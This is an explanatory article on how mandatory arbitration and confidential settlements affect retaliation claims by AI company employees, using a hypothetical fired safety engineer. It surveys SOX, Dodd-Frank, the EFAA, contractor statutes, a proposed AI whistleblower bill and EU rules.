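# Mandatory arbitration and confidential settlement in AI employee retaliation disputes

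## How a retaliation claim becomes private

In the United States, an employee can bring a retaliation claim if she believes her employer fired, demoted or otherwise punished her for reporting a concern, objecting or taking other actions the law protects. Lawyers call these actions "protected activity", and each statute defines the term differently. Courts hear retaliation claims in public, so anyone can read the complaint, follow the motions and attend the trial.

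Mandatory arbitration and confidential settlement take many retaliation disputes out of public view. In mandatory arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court, because the employee agreed to this as a condition of employment before any dispute existed. A confidential settlement ends a dispute by agreement and bars one or both sides from disclosing its terms or the underlying facts. Companies outside the technology industry use both, but at an AI company the employee's concern may be about how the company tested a model or why it released one, which few outsiders can check.

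In a hypothetical case, Joan Keller, a safety engineer at an AI company in San Francisco, objects in writing to the release of a model, saying the company had cut its testing short. The company releases the model anyway and fires her six weeks later, citing performance. For this example, her objection is assumed to count as protected activity under at least one statute, so she has a claim worth bringing.

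### The paperwork at hiring

Two years earlier, Joan signed an arbitration agreement along with her tax forms. The company's lawyers wrote it, she clicked to accept it, and no public office received a copy. Such agreements tend to become public only when a company has to show one to a judge, as SpaceX did in *Soileau v. Space Exploration Technologies Corp.* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2024). SpaceX requires every employee to sign its agreement, which sends claims including discrimination, harassment, fraud and defamation to "final, binding, and confidential arbitration".

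This kind of agreement usually names a provider, a private organisation that supplies the rules and a list of arbitrators and administers the case. Two of the main providers are the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and JAMS. Joan also signed a separate promise to protect the company's confidential information, and that promise applies whether or not she has a dispute.

The arbitration agreement is enforceable under the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA), which Congress passed in 1925 because courts routinely refused to enforce such contracts. Its main rule is that a written agreement to arbitrate is "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", except on grounds that would undo any contract, such as fraud, duress or unconscionability (roughly, gross unfairness). Courts can't refuse enforcement under a rule that singles out arbitration, and the FAA overrides conflicting state laws.

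In *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that employers can hold employees to agreements to arbitrate their claims individually. Stephen Morris, a junior accountant at Ernst & Young, had agreed to this but sued over unpaid overtime on behalf of a nationwide group. He and employees in two companion cases argued that the requirement to arbitrate individually was illegal because federal labour law protects workers' right to act together. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion held that the FAA requires courts to enforce the procedures the parties chose as well as the choice of arbitration, and that labour law contains no clear command to the contrary. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, stressed that the employees had to accept the employer's terms or give up the job.

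If the company also fired four of Joan's colleagues over the same objection, and all five had signed an agreement like Morris's, each would have to bring a separate case. Five arbitrators might each hear one case without learning about the other four. Congress has exempted some claims from forced arbitration, and California has tried to restrict it further, but many ordinary employment claims are not exempt.

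### From the severance offer to the courtroom

When the company fires Joan, a manager gives her a severance agreement, a contract in which a departing employee usually releases legal claims and makes other promises in exchange for money or equity. Hers offers three months' pay. If she signs, the dispute ends there, and because nobody has filed anything, there is no public record of it.

Joan declines. She could now complain to a government agency, because the arbitration agreement binds her and the company but not the government. Joel Soileau, the former employee in the SpaceX case, first complained to California's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Agencies generally keep such complaints out of public view while they investigate, and often afterwards.

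Instead, she sues in state court. Her complaint is public the day she files it, with her name, the company's name and her account of the release decision. It is likely to be the most informative document outsiders ever see about the case, though it gives only her side and no one has yet tested its claims.

The company responds by filing a motion to compel arbitration, asking the court to send the lawsuit to an arbitrator. The judge normally considers whether the parties agreed to arbitrate and whether the agreement covers this dispute. If both are true, the FAA requires the judge to enforce the agreement without deciding whether the company punished Joan for her objection.

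Soileau's case against SpaceX went to arbitration. He had worked for the company at Cape Canaveral, Florida, and lost his job in May 2023. Representing himself, he sought at least $7.67 million, alleging that SpaceX had obstructed the California agency's investigation by misreporting where he worked. That is a tort claim rather than a retaliation claim, but in both kinds of case the court must decide whether the employee agreed to arbitrate and whether the agreement covers the claim. Judge Otis Wright found that Soileau had signed electronically and that the agreement covered "tortious conduct". Soileau also invoked the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act (EFAA), a 2022 statute that lets such disputes stay in court. Wright rejected the argument because the claim in this lawsuit concerned the report to the agency, whatever the original complaint had been about.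 He then paused the case and ordered a joint status report every 90 days. Someone reading such a docket can learn that an arbitration is going on, but very little about what happens in it.

Employees who resist a motion to compel arbitration often argue that the agreement is unconscionable. In California, they must show unfairness both in how the parties made the contract and in its terms, though more of one can make up for less of the other. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained this test in *Frank v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026). Naymon Frank, who signed Tesla's agreement when the company hired him in 2016, could point to unequal bargaining power. The trial court also struck out one clause, which let the parties take certain kinds of dispute to court, as unfairly one-sided. But it enforced the rest of the agreement and the Ninth Circuit agreed,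 so an agreement can still bind an employee after a court strikes an unfair clause.

An employee whose lawyer expects to lose this motion may skip the lawsuit and file directly with the provider. This saves months and legal fees, and it also means there is no public complaint.

### The hearing, and who may talk about it

Joan's case moves to the provider. Under AAA rules, she files a demand that names the parties, describes the claim and states what she wants. The company has 14 days to answer. The arbitrator decides what each side must hand over, hears the witnesses and rules on the claim. There is no jury or public gallery, and courtroom rules of evidence do not apply. A transcript exists only if someone arranges for one.

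Arbitration is still a real adjudication, but unlike a court case, it is closed to the public. JAMS's *Policy on Employment Arbitration Minimum Standards of Procedural Fairness* (2009) sets conditions for any case brought under an arbitration clause the employer required. The arbitrator must be neutral and able to grant every remedy a court could. Each side gets the relevant documents and at least one deposition (sworn questioning before the hearing). The employer pays everything except an initial fee.

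Arbitration is private, which means that outsiders cannot attend the hearing or read the file, but it is not necessarily secret. Whether Joan may describe it afterwards depends on what she has promised.

Arbitration providers' rules require the provider and the arbitrator to keep cases confidential. Under the American Arbitration Association's *Employment/Workplace Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2026), "the AAA and the arbitrator shall keep confidential" everything relating to the arbitration or the award, unless the law, a court order or the parties' agreement requires otherwise. The rule does not place this duty on the parties. The association's statement of principles, *Who We Are*, adds that the parties are generally free to talk about what happened, unless they have agreed with each other to keep it confidential. An earlier version, which the Daily Business Review (2015)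 quoted, used "always" instead of "generally".

JAMS's employment rules of June 2021 follow the same pattern. They require JAMS and the arbitrator to keep the proceeding and the award confidential, except as necessary for a court challenge or enforcement. JAMS's *Employment Arbitration Rules* (2014) has substantially the same wording. The FAA itself does not require confidentiality, as an article in the National Law Review points out. So if nothing else bound her, Joan could talk to a reporter after the hearing, as long as she didn't disclose the company's trade secrets.

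An order from the arbitrator or the contract itself can take that freedom away. AAA rules let the arbitrator make orders about the confidentiality of the proceedings if either party asks, so the company does not need Joan's consent. The JAMS rule is worded more narrowly, to protect trade secrets and other sensitive information. As for the contract, it is unclear whether the word "confidential" in SpaceX's agreement covers only the hearing and the documents, or also the existence of the case and Joan's own account of why she lost her job. Judge Wright had no reason to decide this. Careful drafters avoid the doubt by spelling out what each party may say.

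### The award and the narrow road back to court

The arbitrator's decision, called an award, normally comes within 30 days after the hearing closes under both providers' rules. The arbitrator can issue an interim award earlier, which binds the parties until the final one. JAMS requires written reasons when the employer imposed the arbitration clause, and AAA rules require them unless all parties agree otherwise. So in most cases the arbitrator writes down what happened and why it was or was not unlawful, and the two sides receive copies. The AAA may publish an award, but only after removing the names of parties and witnesses. California also requires providers to post some basic data about cases, but this does not include the arbitrator's reasoning.

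An award is binding, but if the loser does not comply, the winner needs a court to confirm it, which turns it into an enforceable judgment. A party who wants to overturn the award must also go to court, and under the FAA has only three months to do so. The judge does not hear the case again. *Arbitration Vacatur* lists the FAA's four grounds for throwing out an award:

- a party obtained it by corruption, fraud or undue means;
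- an arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt;
- an arbitrator was guilty of misconduct, such as refusing to hear material evidence;
- the arbitrators exceeded their powers.

Legal error is not one of the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for vacating an arbitration award. The parties cannot add it by contract, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Hall Street Associates, L.L.C. v. Mattel, Inc.* (2008) that the statutory grounds are exclusive.

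Frank's appeal against Tesla illustrates how little room this leaves. He argued that the arbitrator had limited his access to evidence, including a deposition of Elon Musk, and had exceeded her powers. On access to evidence, the Ninth Circuit asked only whether he had received a fundamentally fair hearing, and found that he had. To show that the arbitrator had exceeded her powers, he needed more than "even a serious error". The award had to be completely irrational or show manifest disregard of the law, and the court found that disagreement with the arbitrator's rulings did "not approach this high bar". The May 1, 2026 decision is unpublished and sets no precedent, but it applied tests from older decisions that do. Frank had brought discrimination and other claims rather than a whistleblower case, but the same standard of review would apply to Joan.

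Frank sued in January 2022, so the public part of his dispute lasted more than four years. Yet the appeals court's five-page decision does not describe the events he complained of or the kind of discrimination he alleged. *9th Circ. Backs Tesla In Challenge To Race Bias Arbitration* (Berg, 2026) identifies it as race discrimination.

Court proceedings can also make a private award public. A judge can seal parts of a filing for good reason, so Glaser Weil's *Arbitration Snags And How To Unsnag Them*, a law firm article, goes too far in warning clients that confirming an award puts it on the public record and leaves no way to protect the evidence it discusses. The risk is still real for a company that wants silence, but such a company can often avoid it by paying what it owes. A company that wins outright may have nothing to collect and so no need for a judgment.

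Where the court record ends up depends on how the case began. In the Ninth Circuit's *Tesla Motors, Inc. v. Balan* (2025), a federal court had confirmed a zero-dollar award that Tesla won against a former engineer. The appeals court set the confirmation aside because a zero-dollar award could not meet the minimum amount required for federal jurisdiction over such a petition. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules That Federal Courts Retain Jurisdiction* (2026) reports that a year later, in *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that a federal court that pauses a lawsuit for arbitration can later confirm or overturn the award without any new basis for jurisdiction. If the company had moved Joan's lawsuit to federal court, as SpaceX did with Soileau's, her award could end up on the same docket as her complaint. If she had gone straight to arbitration, someone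 searching for the outcome might have to look in state court and might find nothing there.

### What a settlement contains

Joan and the company can settle at any point, including the week before the hearing or while an appeal is pending. In an ordinary individual case, no judge reviews the terms. If a lawsuit is open, the public sees a short notice of dismissal. If they settle during arbitration, they can ask the arbitrator to write the terms into a "consent award", which the American Arbitration Association will not publish unless they agree. A JAMS arbitrator may refuse to sign a consent award if its terms look illegal.

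The main clause of the contract is the release, in which Joan gives up all claims arising from her employment, including ones she does not yet know about, in exchange for payment from the company. The other clauses deal with what she may say.

A nondisclosure clause is a promise not to reveal specified information. It may cover only the settlement amount, or it may also cover the events behind the dispute, in which case Joan could no longer explain why she thought the testing was too short. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can cover true statements. If it does, Joan could not defend herself by showing that her criticism was true, as she could in a defamation suit, because the company would be suing her for breaking the promise. The company may promise not to criticise Joan in return, though it often limits that promise to a few named executives.

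Some agreements also fix a sum for each breach, say $50,000 per disclosure. If Joan spoke to a journalist, the company would then have to prove only that she made the remark, and not how much it cost the company, which is hard to prove. Courts can refuse to enforce a sum that works as a punishment and bears no reasonable relation to the likely harm, but Joan would have to risk owing the money to find out whether a court would refuse in her case.

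A carefully drafted settlement includes exceptions to confidentiality that let Joan report suspected violations to government agencies, testify when the law compels her, and speak to her lawyer, spouse and tax adviser. Federal and state law require some of these exceptions. They don't cover speaking to the press, former colleagues or outside researchers, so a regulator may learn exactly what happened at her company while everyone else sees only a one-line dismissal.

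Joan's hiring papers and her settlement might use identical words to promise confidentiality, but she agreed to them in very different positions. At hiring, she could not know whether there would be a dispute or what it would be about. The company gave everyone the same form and paid her nothing extra for silence. By the time she settles, she knows the facts and can hold out for more money or a narrower clause. The best argument for confidential settlements rests on this kind of informed bargaining, since some employees want privacy and a quick end, and companies will pay for them. That argument does little to justify silence promised in advance. It also doesn't account for people outside the agreement who have an interest in the information, such as the engineers still working on the next release.

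A severance agreement falls between the two. Joan would have signed it after the firing, when she knew what had happened, but perhaps within a few days and before any lawyer had told her what her claim was worth. The law often treats agreements signed before a dispute differently from those signed after it. The EFAA, for example, lets an employee escape a "predispute" arbitration agreement but still lets her choose arbitration after the dispute arises.

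## Federal statutes that let a retaliation claim stay in court

Congress has made several exceptions to the FAA's rule that judges must enforce arbitration agreements, usually in response to a particular scandal. None was written for artificial intelligence, so Joan Keller, the fired safety engineer, would need an existing statute that covers both her employer and her complaint.

### Fraud reports under Sarbanes-Oxley

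The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) forbids public companies to punish employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, or a breach of a federal law against defrauding shareholders (*18 U.S.C. § 1514A*). An employee can report to a federal agency, Congress or her supervisor, and the law protects her even if that belief turns out to be wrong. If she wins her case, she gets her job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including her legal fees.

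For its first eight years the section had no arbitration exception, so employers could send these claims to an arbitrator like any others. Congress added the exception in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act. An employee now cannot waive her SOX rights and remedies by any agreement, "including by a predispute arbitration agreement". Under a second sentence, which the New York Law Journal quotes in full, no "predispute arbitration agreement shall be valid or enforceable" if it requires arbitration of a dispute arising under the section. Some courts have refused to apply this to agreements signed before 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)*, a digest of rulings, but few people at AI labs signed theirs that long ago.

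The exception covers only disputes "arising under this section", so an employee's other claims can still go to arbitration. In *Santoro v. Accenture* (4th Cir. 2014), a former Accenture employee sued over age discrimination, medical leave and benefits, but had no whistleblower claim. He argued that his arbitration agreement was void because it made no exception for whistleblower claims, which Congress had said such agreements could not cover. The Fourth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that only whistleblowers could use the Dodd-Frank provisions. If Joan sued under SOX and also claimed an unpaid bonus, she could have to arbitrate the bonus claim privately while her claim about the firing went ahead in public court.

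SOX also requires the employee to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation. She can go to federal court only if the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of the complaint. In *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019), the federal appeals court for New York agreed that Erin Daly's SOX claim could not go to arbitration, but held that the trial court had no power to hear it because she had not properly taken it through the Labor Department. All her other claims went to arbitration, so none stayed in court.

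Besides amending SOX, the Dodd-Frank Act created a separate retaliation claim for people who report securities violations. This claim is in some ways better for employees, since they can recover double back pay and sue without going to the Labor Department. But Congress did not exempt this claim from mandatory arbitration.

Boris Khazin sued TD Ameritrade under this provision, alleging that it had fired him for reporting securities violations to his supervisor. He had signed an arbitration agreement, but he argued that Dodd-Frank's restrictions on arbitration invalidated it. The Third Circuit, the first appeals court to consider the question, ruled against him in *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade Holding Corp.* (2014). This surprised many lawyers. Most commentary since 2010 had assumed that the restrictions also covered Dodd-Frank's own retaliation claim, according to Debevoise's *Third Circuit Affirms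 Enforceability of Pre-Dispute Arbitration Agreements for Whistleblower Claims* (2014).

Zuckerman Law's *Dodd-Frank Retaliation Claims Not Exempt from Mandatory Arbitration*, by a firm that represents whistleblowers, treats the missing exemption as an apparent drafting error. The 2010 act exempted three other whistleblower provisions from arbitration, and it is hard to think of a policy reason for not exempting this one. The judges in *Khazin* concluded from the same pattern that Congress omitted the exemption on purpose, since it knew how to write one when it wanted to. A drafting error seems at least as likely, but courts apply the text that Congress enacted, and the court in *Daly* reached the same result as *Khazin*.

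In 2018 the Supreme Court narrowed the Dodd-Frank claim further, holding in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that only people who have reported to the SEC can bring it. Someone like Khazin, who had told only his supervisor, would now have no Dodd-Frank claim.

The gap matters most at privately held labs. SOX mostly covers public companies, while a Dodd-Frank claim can be brought against any kind of employer. If an engineer at a private lab tells the SEC that management lied to investors and the lab fires her for it, she has a federal retaliation claim, but the lab can insist on arbitration. The SEC has separate rules against impeding such reports, but they do not let her take her claim to court.

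### What a stock listing changes

SOX's retaliation section covers companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. Companies that list shares on a stock exchange are covered, and those that sell bonds to the public can be. Since 2010 the section has also covered any subsidiary or affiliate whose results are included in the parent's consolidated financial statements. It therefore protects employees of Google DeepMind as it does those of its listed parent, Alphabet. It also protects people who work on AI at Meta, Microsoft or Amazon.

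xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, shows how quickly this can change. It was a private company until SpaceX acquired it in early 2026. SpaceX has since listed its own shares, and Boursorama's *SpaceX doit faire face à des accusations de discrimination sexuelle*, a November 2026 news report, gives its ticker as SPCX. A parent normally consolidates the results of a company it controls. If SpaceX does so with xAI, an xAI engineer who reports a suspected securities fraud can now take a retaliation claim to court whatever arbitration agreement she signed. Two years earlier, an engineer with the same complaint and the same agreement could not have.

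Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, as Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The retaliation section of SOX applies to a company only if it has registered securities or a duty to file reports, and an offering creates that duty only when the registration takes effect. The filing alone therefore does not bring a company under that section, although other parts of SOX apply to any "issuer", a term that includes a company with a pending registration statement. An employee fired in the weeks between the filing and the effective date would probably have no SOX claim. The same is true of OpenAI's employees as long as the company has neither registered securities nor a duty to report.

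In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that SOX protects employees of a public company's private contractors. The plaintiffs worked for private firms that advised and managed public mutual funds, which had no employees of their own. The same rule could conceivably protect employees of a private firm that tests models for Alphabet, although lower courts have tended to limit *Lawson* to reports about fraud connected with the public company.

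Even after a company goes public, SOX protects only reports on certain subjects, including fraud and violations of SEC rules. Suppose Joan, at such a company, writes in a memo, "We cut the biosecurity tests from six weeks to nine days, and I don't think the model is safe to release." Her memo could be true and important without being a report of either. Now suppose the company told investors in its prospectus that it completes a fixed set of tests before every release, and Joan writes to her manager that this is false for the new model. She has reported that the company may be misleading its shareholders, which is much closer to what SOX protects.

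An employee is more likely to write the second memo if the lab is publicly listed. A public company has to describe its business and risks to investors in detail, and a lab that does so will probably describe its safety practices. An employee can compare those descriptions with what she sees at work. But she has to make the connection to investors herself, before the company fires her.

### Baig v. Meta

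Attaullah Baig, the former head of security at WhatsApp, has argued over this distinction in open court for more than a year. He sued WhatsApp's owner, Meta, in September 2025 and also named Mark Zuckerberg and four other current or former executives as defendants.

His concerns were technical. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit*, sets out the allegations. Soon after joining in 2021, Baig ran a red-team exercise, a simulated attack on the company's own systems. He says it revealed that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could move or steal it without leaving a trace. In October 2022 he told WhatsApp's senior leaders about six failures:

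- WhatsApp had no complete list of the user data it collected.
- It had no complete list of the systems that stored the data.
- About 1,500 engineers could see protected data without a business reason.
- Nobody monitored who looked at it.
- There was no round-the-clock team to detect breaches.
- Attackers were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day.

Baig says he told the leaders that these failures violated a 2020 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) privacy order against the company and might also amount to securities fraud. By his account, two years of retaliation followed, including lower performance ratings, micromanagement and sabotage of his projects. He wrote to Zuckerberg and Meta's general counsel about the failures, the retaliation and what he described as falsified security reports. Meta fired him soon after he told Zuckerberg that he had gone to the SEC. The company denies retaliating.

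Because Baig sued under SOX, Meta could not have used an arbitration agreement to move his claim out of court. It asked the court to dismiss the claim instead, and at first it succeeded. On March 23, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules. He also had not alleged facts that matched the elements of securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Baig had also relied on SEC requirements for internal controls, but Law360's case summary, *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*, says the judge did not think his reports related to internal *accounting* controls. Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) describes the suit as one over possible violations of the FTC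 order. The complaint was weak because breaking an FTC privacy order is not among the violations SOX lists.

Beeler dismissed the case without prejudice, so Baig could amend his complaint. In September 2026 the judge let part of a later version proceed because it plausibly alleged that Baig had reported violations of SEC rules (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). In October Meta asked for a permanent dismissal of the fourth version, arguing that Baig was reviving theories the court had already rejected and still had not shown that the managers behind the alleged retaliation knew about his protected reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*).

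Meta lost that motion on November 27. *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the court found it plausible that the company and three executives knew or suspected that Baig had accused Meta of misleading investors about its privacy programme. Meta and the executives must now answer the retaliation claim, but Baig has not yet proved the allegations.

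The surviving claim is about what investors were told, and the security failures matter to it mainly because they may have made those statements misleading. Baig could rewrite his complaint this way because, by his account, he had raised securities violations with Meta while he still worked there. An engineer who had written only that a system was unsafe would have had nothing to add if the court had dismissed her complaint in March. Her lawsuit would still have left a detailed public account of what she said was wrong. Baig's six allegations were public from the day he filed, including during the months when he had no live claim.

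### The exception for sexual harassment and assault

The EFAA is the exception that has recently let the most claims into court. It became law on March 3, 2022, and lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault choose to cancel their arbitration agreement with any employer. It applies "with respect to a case" that relates to the harassment or assault dispute, while SOX refers to a dispute arising under one section. Courts have since given this difference in wording great practical effect.

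In the Ninth Circuit's *Ding v. Structure Therapeutics, Inc.* (2026), a drug company fired Ding Ding about three months after she became its chief financial officer. Her job offer required "final, binding and confidential arbitration" with JAMS. In October 2022 she began an arbitration there, claiming discrimination, retaliation and harassment based on her national origin and on her status as a victim of domestic violence, because the company had fired her two weeks after an assault left her with visible injuries.

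After about a year of arbitration, she withdrew, saying the company had paid its fees late, and in 2024 she sued. By then the company had handed over an email in which its chief executive described the "ideal phenotype" for her job and gave two men as examples. She also learned that he had relied on complaints from male bankers that she lectured them. She now claimed that the harassment was because of her sex.

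The company argued that Ding had already chosen arbitration. Judge Sanchez, writing for the majority, held that she couldn't have given up a choice she did not yet know she had. An employee who knows the facts and arbitrates anyway can still lose her right to go to court. Judge Rawlinson, dissenting, thought the statute allowed only one choice, and that Ding had made hers when she filed with JAMS. She pointed out that an employer who litigates for a year usually loses its right to demand arbitration, and she saw no reason to treat employees differently. This is a fair point about an employee who holds back a claim she knows about, but it is weaker against Ding, because the trial court had found that she did not know.

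The majority also held that Ding could bring her entire case in court, including the part about domestic violence, because the statute applies to a "case" and not to a claim. HR Dive reports that the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, had ruled the same way in February 2026. A published opinion now describes the "phenotype" email, which came out of a confidential process.

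*Holland-Thielen v. SpaceX*, decided on November 10, 2026, is closer to a whistleblower case. In June 2022 a group of SpaceX engineers circulated an open letter calling Musk's Twitter posts "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment". According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*, they asked executives to distance the company from the posts and enforce its harassment policy. SpaceX fired four of the authors the next day and four more within weeks. All eight had signed arbitration agreements. The National Labor Relations Board dropped a separate complaint about the firings in February 2026, after another agency claimed jurisdiction over SpaceX.

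The eight engineers sued in 2024 for sexual harassment, discrimination, whistleblower retaliation and wrongful termination, among other claims. SpaceX wanted arbitration, arguing that the EFAA should apply only if the complaint described harassment serious enough to survive a motion to dismiss, and that Musk's posts did not meet that standard. The appeals court disagreed by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Pleading Standard Test for EFAA Arbitration Exception*, the court reasoned that the statute covers conduct "alleged to constitute sexual harassment", and that in ordinary English people can allege something without proving it or even making a strong case for it. A judge should therefore ask only whether the complaint describes conduct that the employee says was harassment and is suing over.

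The court also ruled on retaliation. The only claim all eight engineers shared was that SpaceX had fired them for objecting, as Seyfarth Shaw's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), an article for employers, notes. The majority held that a dispute over firing people for opposing what they call sexual harassment is itself one "relating to" sexual harassment. An employee can therefore use the EFAA without having been harassed herself. Under *Ding*, her whole case then stays in court with that claim.

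Judge Tung dissented, writing that under the majority's view a plaintiff need only "say the magic words" to avoid an arbitration agreement. The majority answered that a court can still dismiss a weak harassment claim, punish a frivolous one, and then send the remaining claims to arbitration. Tung doubted that the last step would work, because an employer that first asks a court to dismiss a claim may lose its right to arbitrate. His worry is reasonable for a complaint that attaches one thin harassment allegation to a large dispute about something else. The majority said that a "cursory or peripheral reference" would not be enough, but later courts will have to decide what that means. The standard made little difference to these eight engineers, since the majority also found that their retaliation claims would have met SpaceX's stricter test.

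Trial judges in New York had already taken the stricter view. In *Yost v. Everyrealm* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan required a plausible harassment claim, found none and sent the dispute to arbitration. In *Mera v. SA Hospitality Group*, decided the same year, another judge there kept the harassment claims in court but sent an unrelated wage claim to arbitration. A California federal court following *Ding* would have kept both in court. Courts in the two states differ less on retaliation, since the federal appeals court in New York held in *Olivieri v. Stifel* (2024) that the EFAA covers retaliation for reporting sexual harassment.

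SpaceX can ask the Supreme Court to review *Holland-Thielen*, and California's state courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit on federal law. For that reason, Seyfarth Shaw advises employers who want arbitration to consider staying in state court. The EFAA also does not apply to disputes that arose before it became law. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent *Combs v. Netflix* to arbitration on that ground, as Mayer Brown (2026) reports.

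The EFAA doesn't help Joan. She objected to a shortened test, and neither her objection nor her firing had anything to do with sexual harassment. No court has read "relates to" broadly enough to cover a case like hers, and the reading in *Holland-Thielen* isn't nearly that broad. Soileau had already tried to use the statute against SpaceX and failed for a similar reason.

Joan's position would be different if her dispute also involved harassment. Jenna Shumway, who managed security for classified government programmes at SpaceX, sued the company in 2025 for discrimination, sexual harassment and retaliation, and also alleged security violations, as Alamalhodaei (2025) reported for TechCrunch. The trial court applied the EFAA and kept her whole case in court. SpaceX appealed, and in June 2026 the National Women's Law Center and two other groups filed a brief supporting her. NWLC's *Shumway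 v. SpaceX, et al.* summarises the brief. If she wins, a court will publicly hear her allegations about the handling of classified programmes because she also alleges sexual harassment. A colleague who reported only the security violations would need another statute to stay in court.

### Federal contractors

The federal statutes for government contractors come closest to describing an AI safety complaint. Under 41 U.S.C. § 4712, a company with a federal contract or grant may not punish an employee for disclosing gross mismanagement of the contract, gross waste of federal money, a breach of the law related to the contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". She can disclose these things to Congress, an inspector general, or a manager at the company whose job includes investigating misconduct. A parallel statute, 10 U.S.C. § 4701, covers contractors of the Defense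 Department and NASA.

Many AI companies are federal contractors. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose Joan had told the company's head of compliance that the new model gave usable instructions for making a pathogen, and that nobody had finished testing the safeguard against it. That might well count as a specific danger to public safety, though a general worry that AI is advancing too fast would not. The public safety wording does not mention the government contract, so she could argue that it doesn't matter whether the government was buying this model. The company would surely argue that it does. The law also has a large exception for work with the intelligence agencies.

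Under section 4712, an employee first complains to the agency's inspector general. If the agency denies relief or takes too long, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. It is unclear whether she can do so if she has signed an arbitration agreement. Section 4712 provides that its rights and remedies "may not be waived by any agreement, policy, form, or condition of employment". SOX has nearly the same sentence, but Congress added the words "including by a predispute arbitration agreement" and a separate ban on such agreements, neither of which appears in section 4712.

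In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, sent a retaliation claim to arbitration. Robertson alleged that his employer, a contractor for the Department of Veterans Affairs, had fired him for reporting misconduct. The court reasoned that a statute must be clear to override the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA), and that the one he sued under did not mention arbitration.

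When Robertson asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the justices invited the government's view. The U.S. Solicitor General (2022) argued that the Fifth Circuit was wrong because section 4712 forbids waiving its remedies, and an agreement that takes away the right to sue in federal court waives one of them. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, so the Fifth Circuit's decision stands.

The Solicitor General's reading fits the wording of the clause more naturally, but *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012) is a difficult precedent for it. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a consumer statute that gave people a right to sue and barred them from waiving their rights was not clear enough to stop arbitration. An employer can also argue, as in *Khazin*, that Congress mentions arbitration explicitly when it means to restrict it. The defence statute has the same no-waiver wording and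 so the same problem. An employee in California could still ask the Ninth Circuit to disagree with the Fifth, but she could not count on it doing so, and she might spend a year litigating whether her claim belongs in court or in arbitration.

### A bill for AI employees, and the European rule

Congress could close most of these gaps by passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would cover private and public companies and protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security vulnerability that could let someone steal a model, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. It would also bar employers from using an arbitration agreement to make employees waive these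 rights.

Under this bill, Joan would not have to show that shareholders had been misled or that the government was a customer. She would still have to show that the danger she reported was substantial and specific, and the company would no doubt argue that nine days of testing was enough, but they would have that argument in court. Congress has not enacted the bill. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

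*Restoring Justice for Workers*, a U.S. House bill from Representative Jerrold Nadler, is a broader proposal that targets forced arbitration of employment disputes in general. It would benefit AI employees along with other workers, whatever the subject of their complaints. The findings in its July 2026 text state that most workers have little or no meaningful choice about arbitration clauses and often don't know they have agreed to them. The bill would face opposition from every industry that uses these clauses, while a bill limited to AI has fewer natural opponents.

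The European Union already has such a rule. Article 24 of its 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to ensure that nobody can waive or limit the directive's rights and remedies by any agreement, "including a pre-dispute arbitration agreement". The wording closely resembles SOX's, but the directive protects a much wider range of reports, covering breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, public health, the environment and data protection, at private companies as well as public ones. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act itself from August 2026.

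If an engineer at a lab's Paris or Dublin office reports that the company skipped a risk assessment required by the AI Act, her complaint is therefore protected, and she can't sign away her access to a court in advance. Her report must concern a breach of the law, so if the law did not require the missing test, she could have much the same difficulty as Joan. The protection also comes through each country's own legislation, and it is unlikely to help an employee who lives in San Francisco and works under a California contract.

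| Law | Employers covered | Complaints covered | Effect on an arbitration agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOX, 18 U.S.C. § 1514A | Companies with SEC-registered securities or reporting duties, their consolidated subsidiaries, and some contractors | Suspected mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, shareholder fraud | Void for the SOX claim only |
| Dodd-Frank's own retaliation claim | Any employer | Securities violations reported to the SEC | Enforceable (*Khazin*, *Daly*) |
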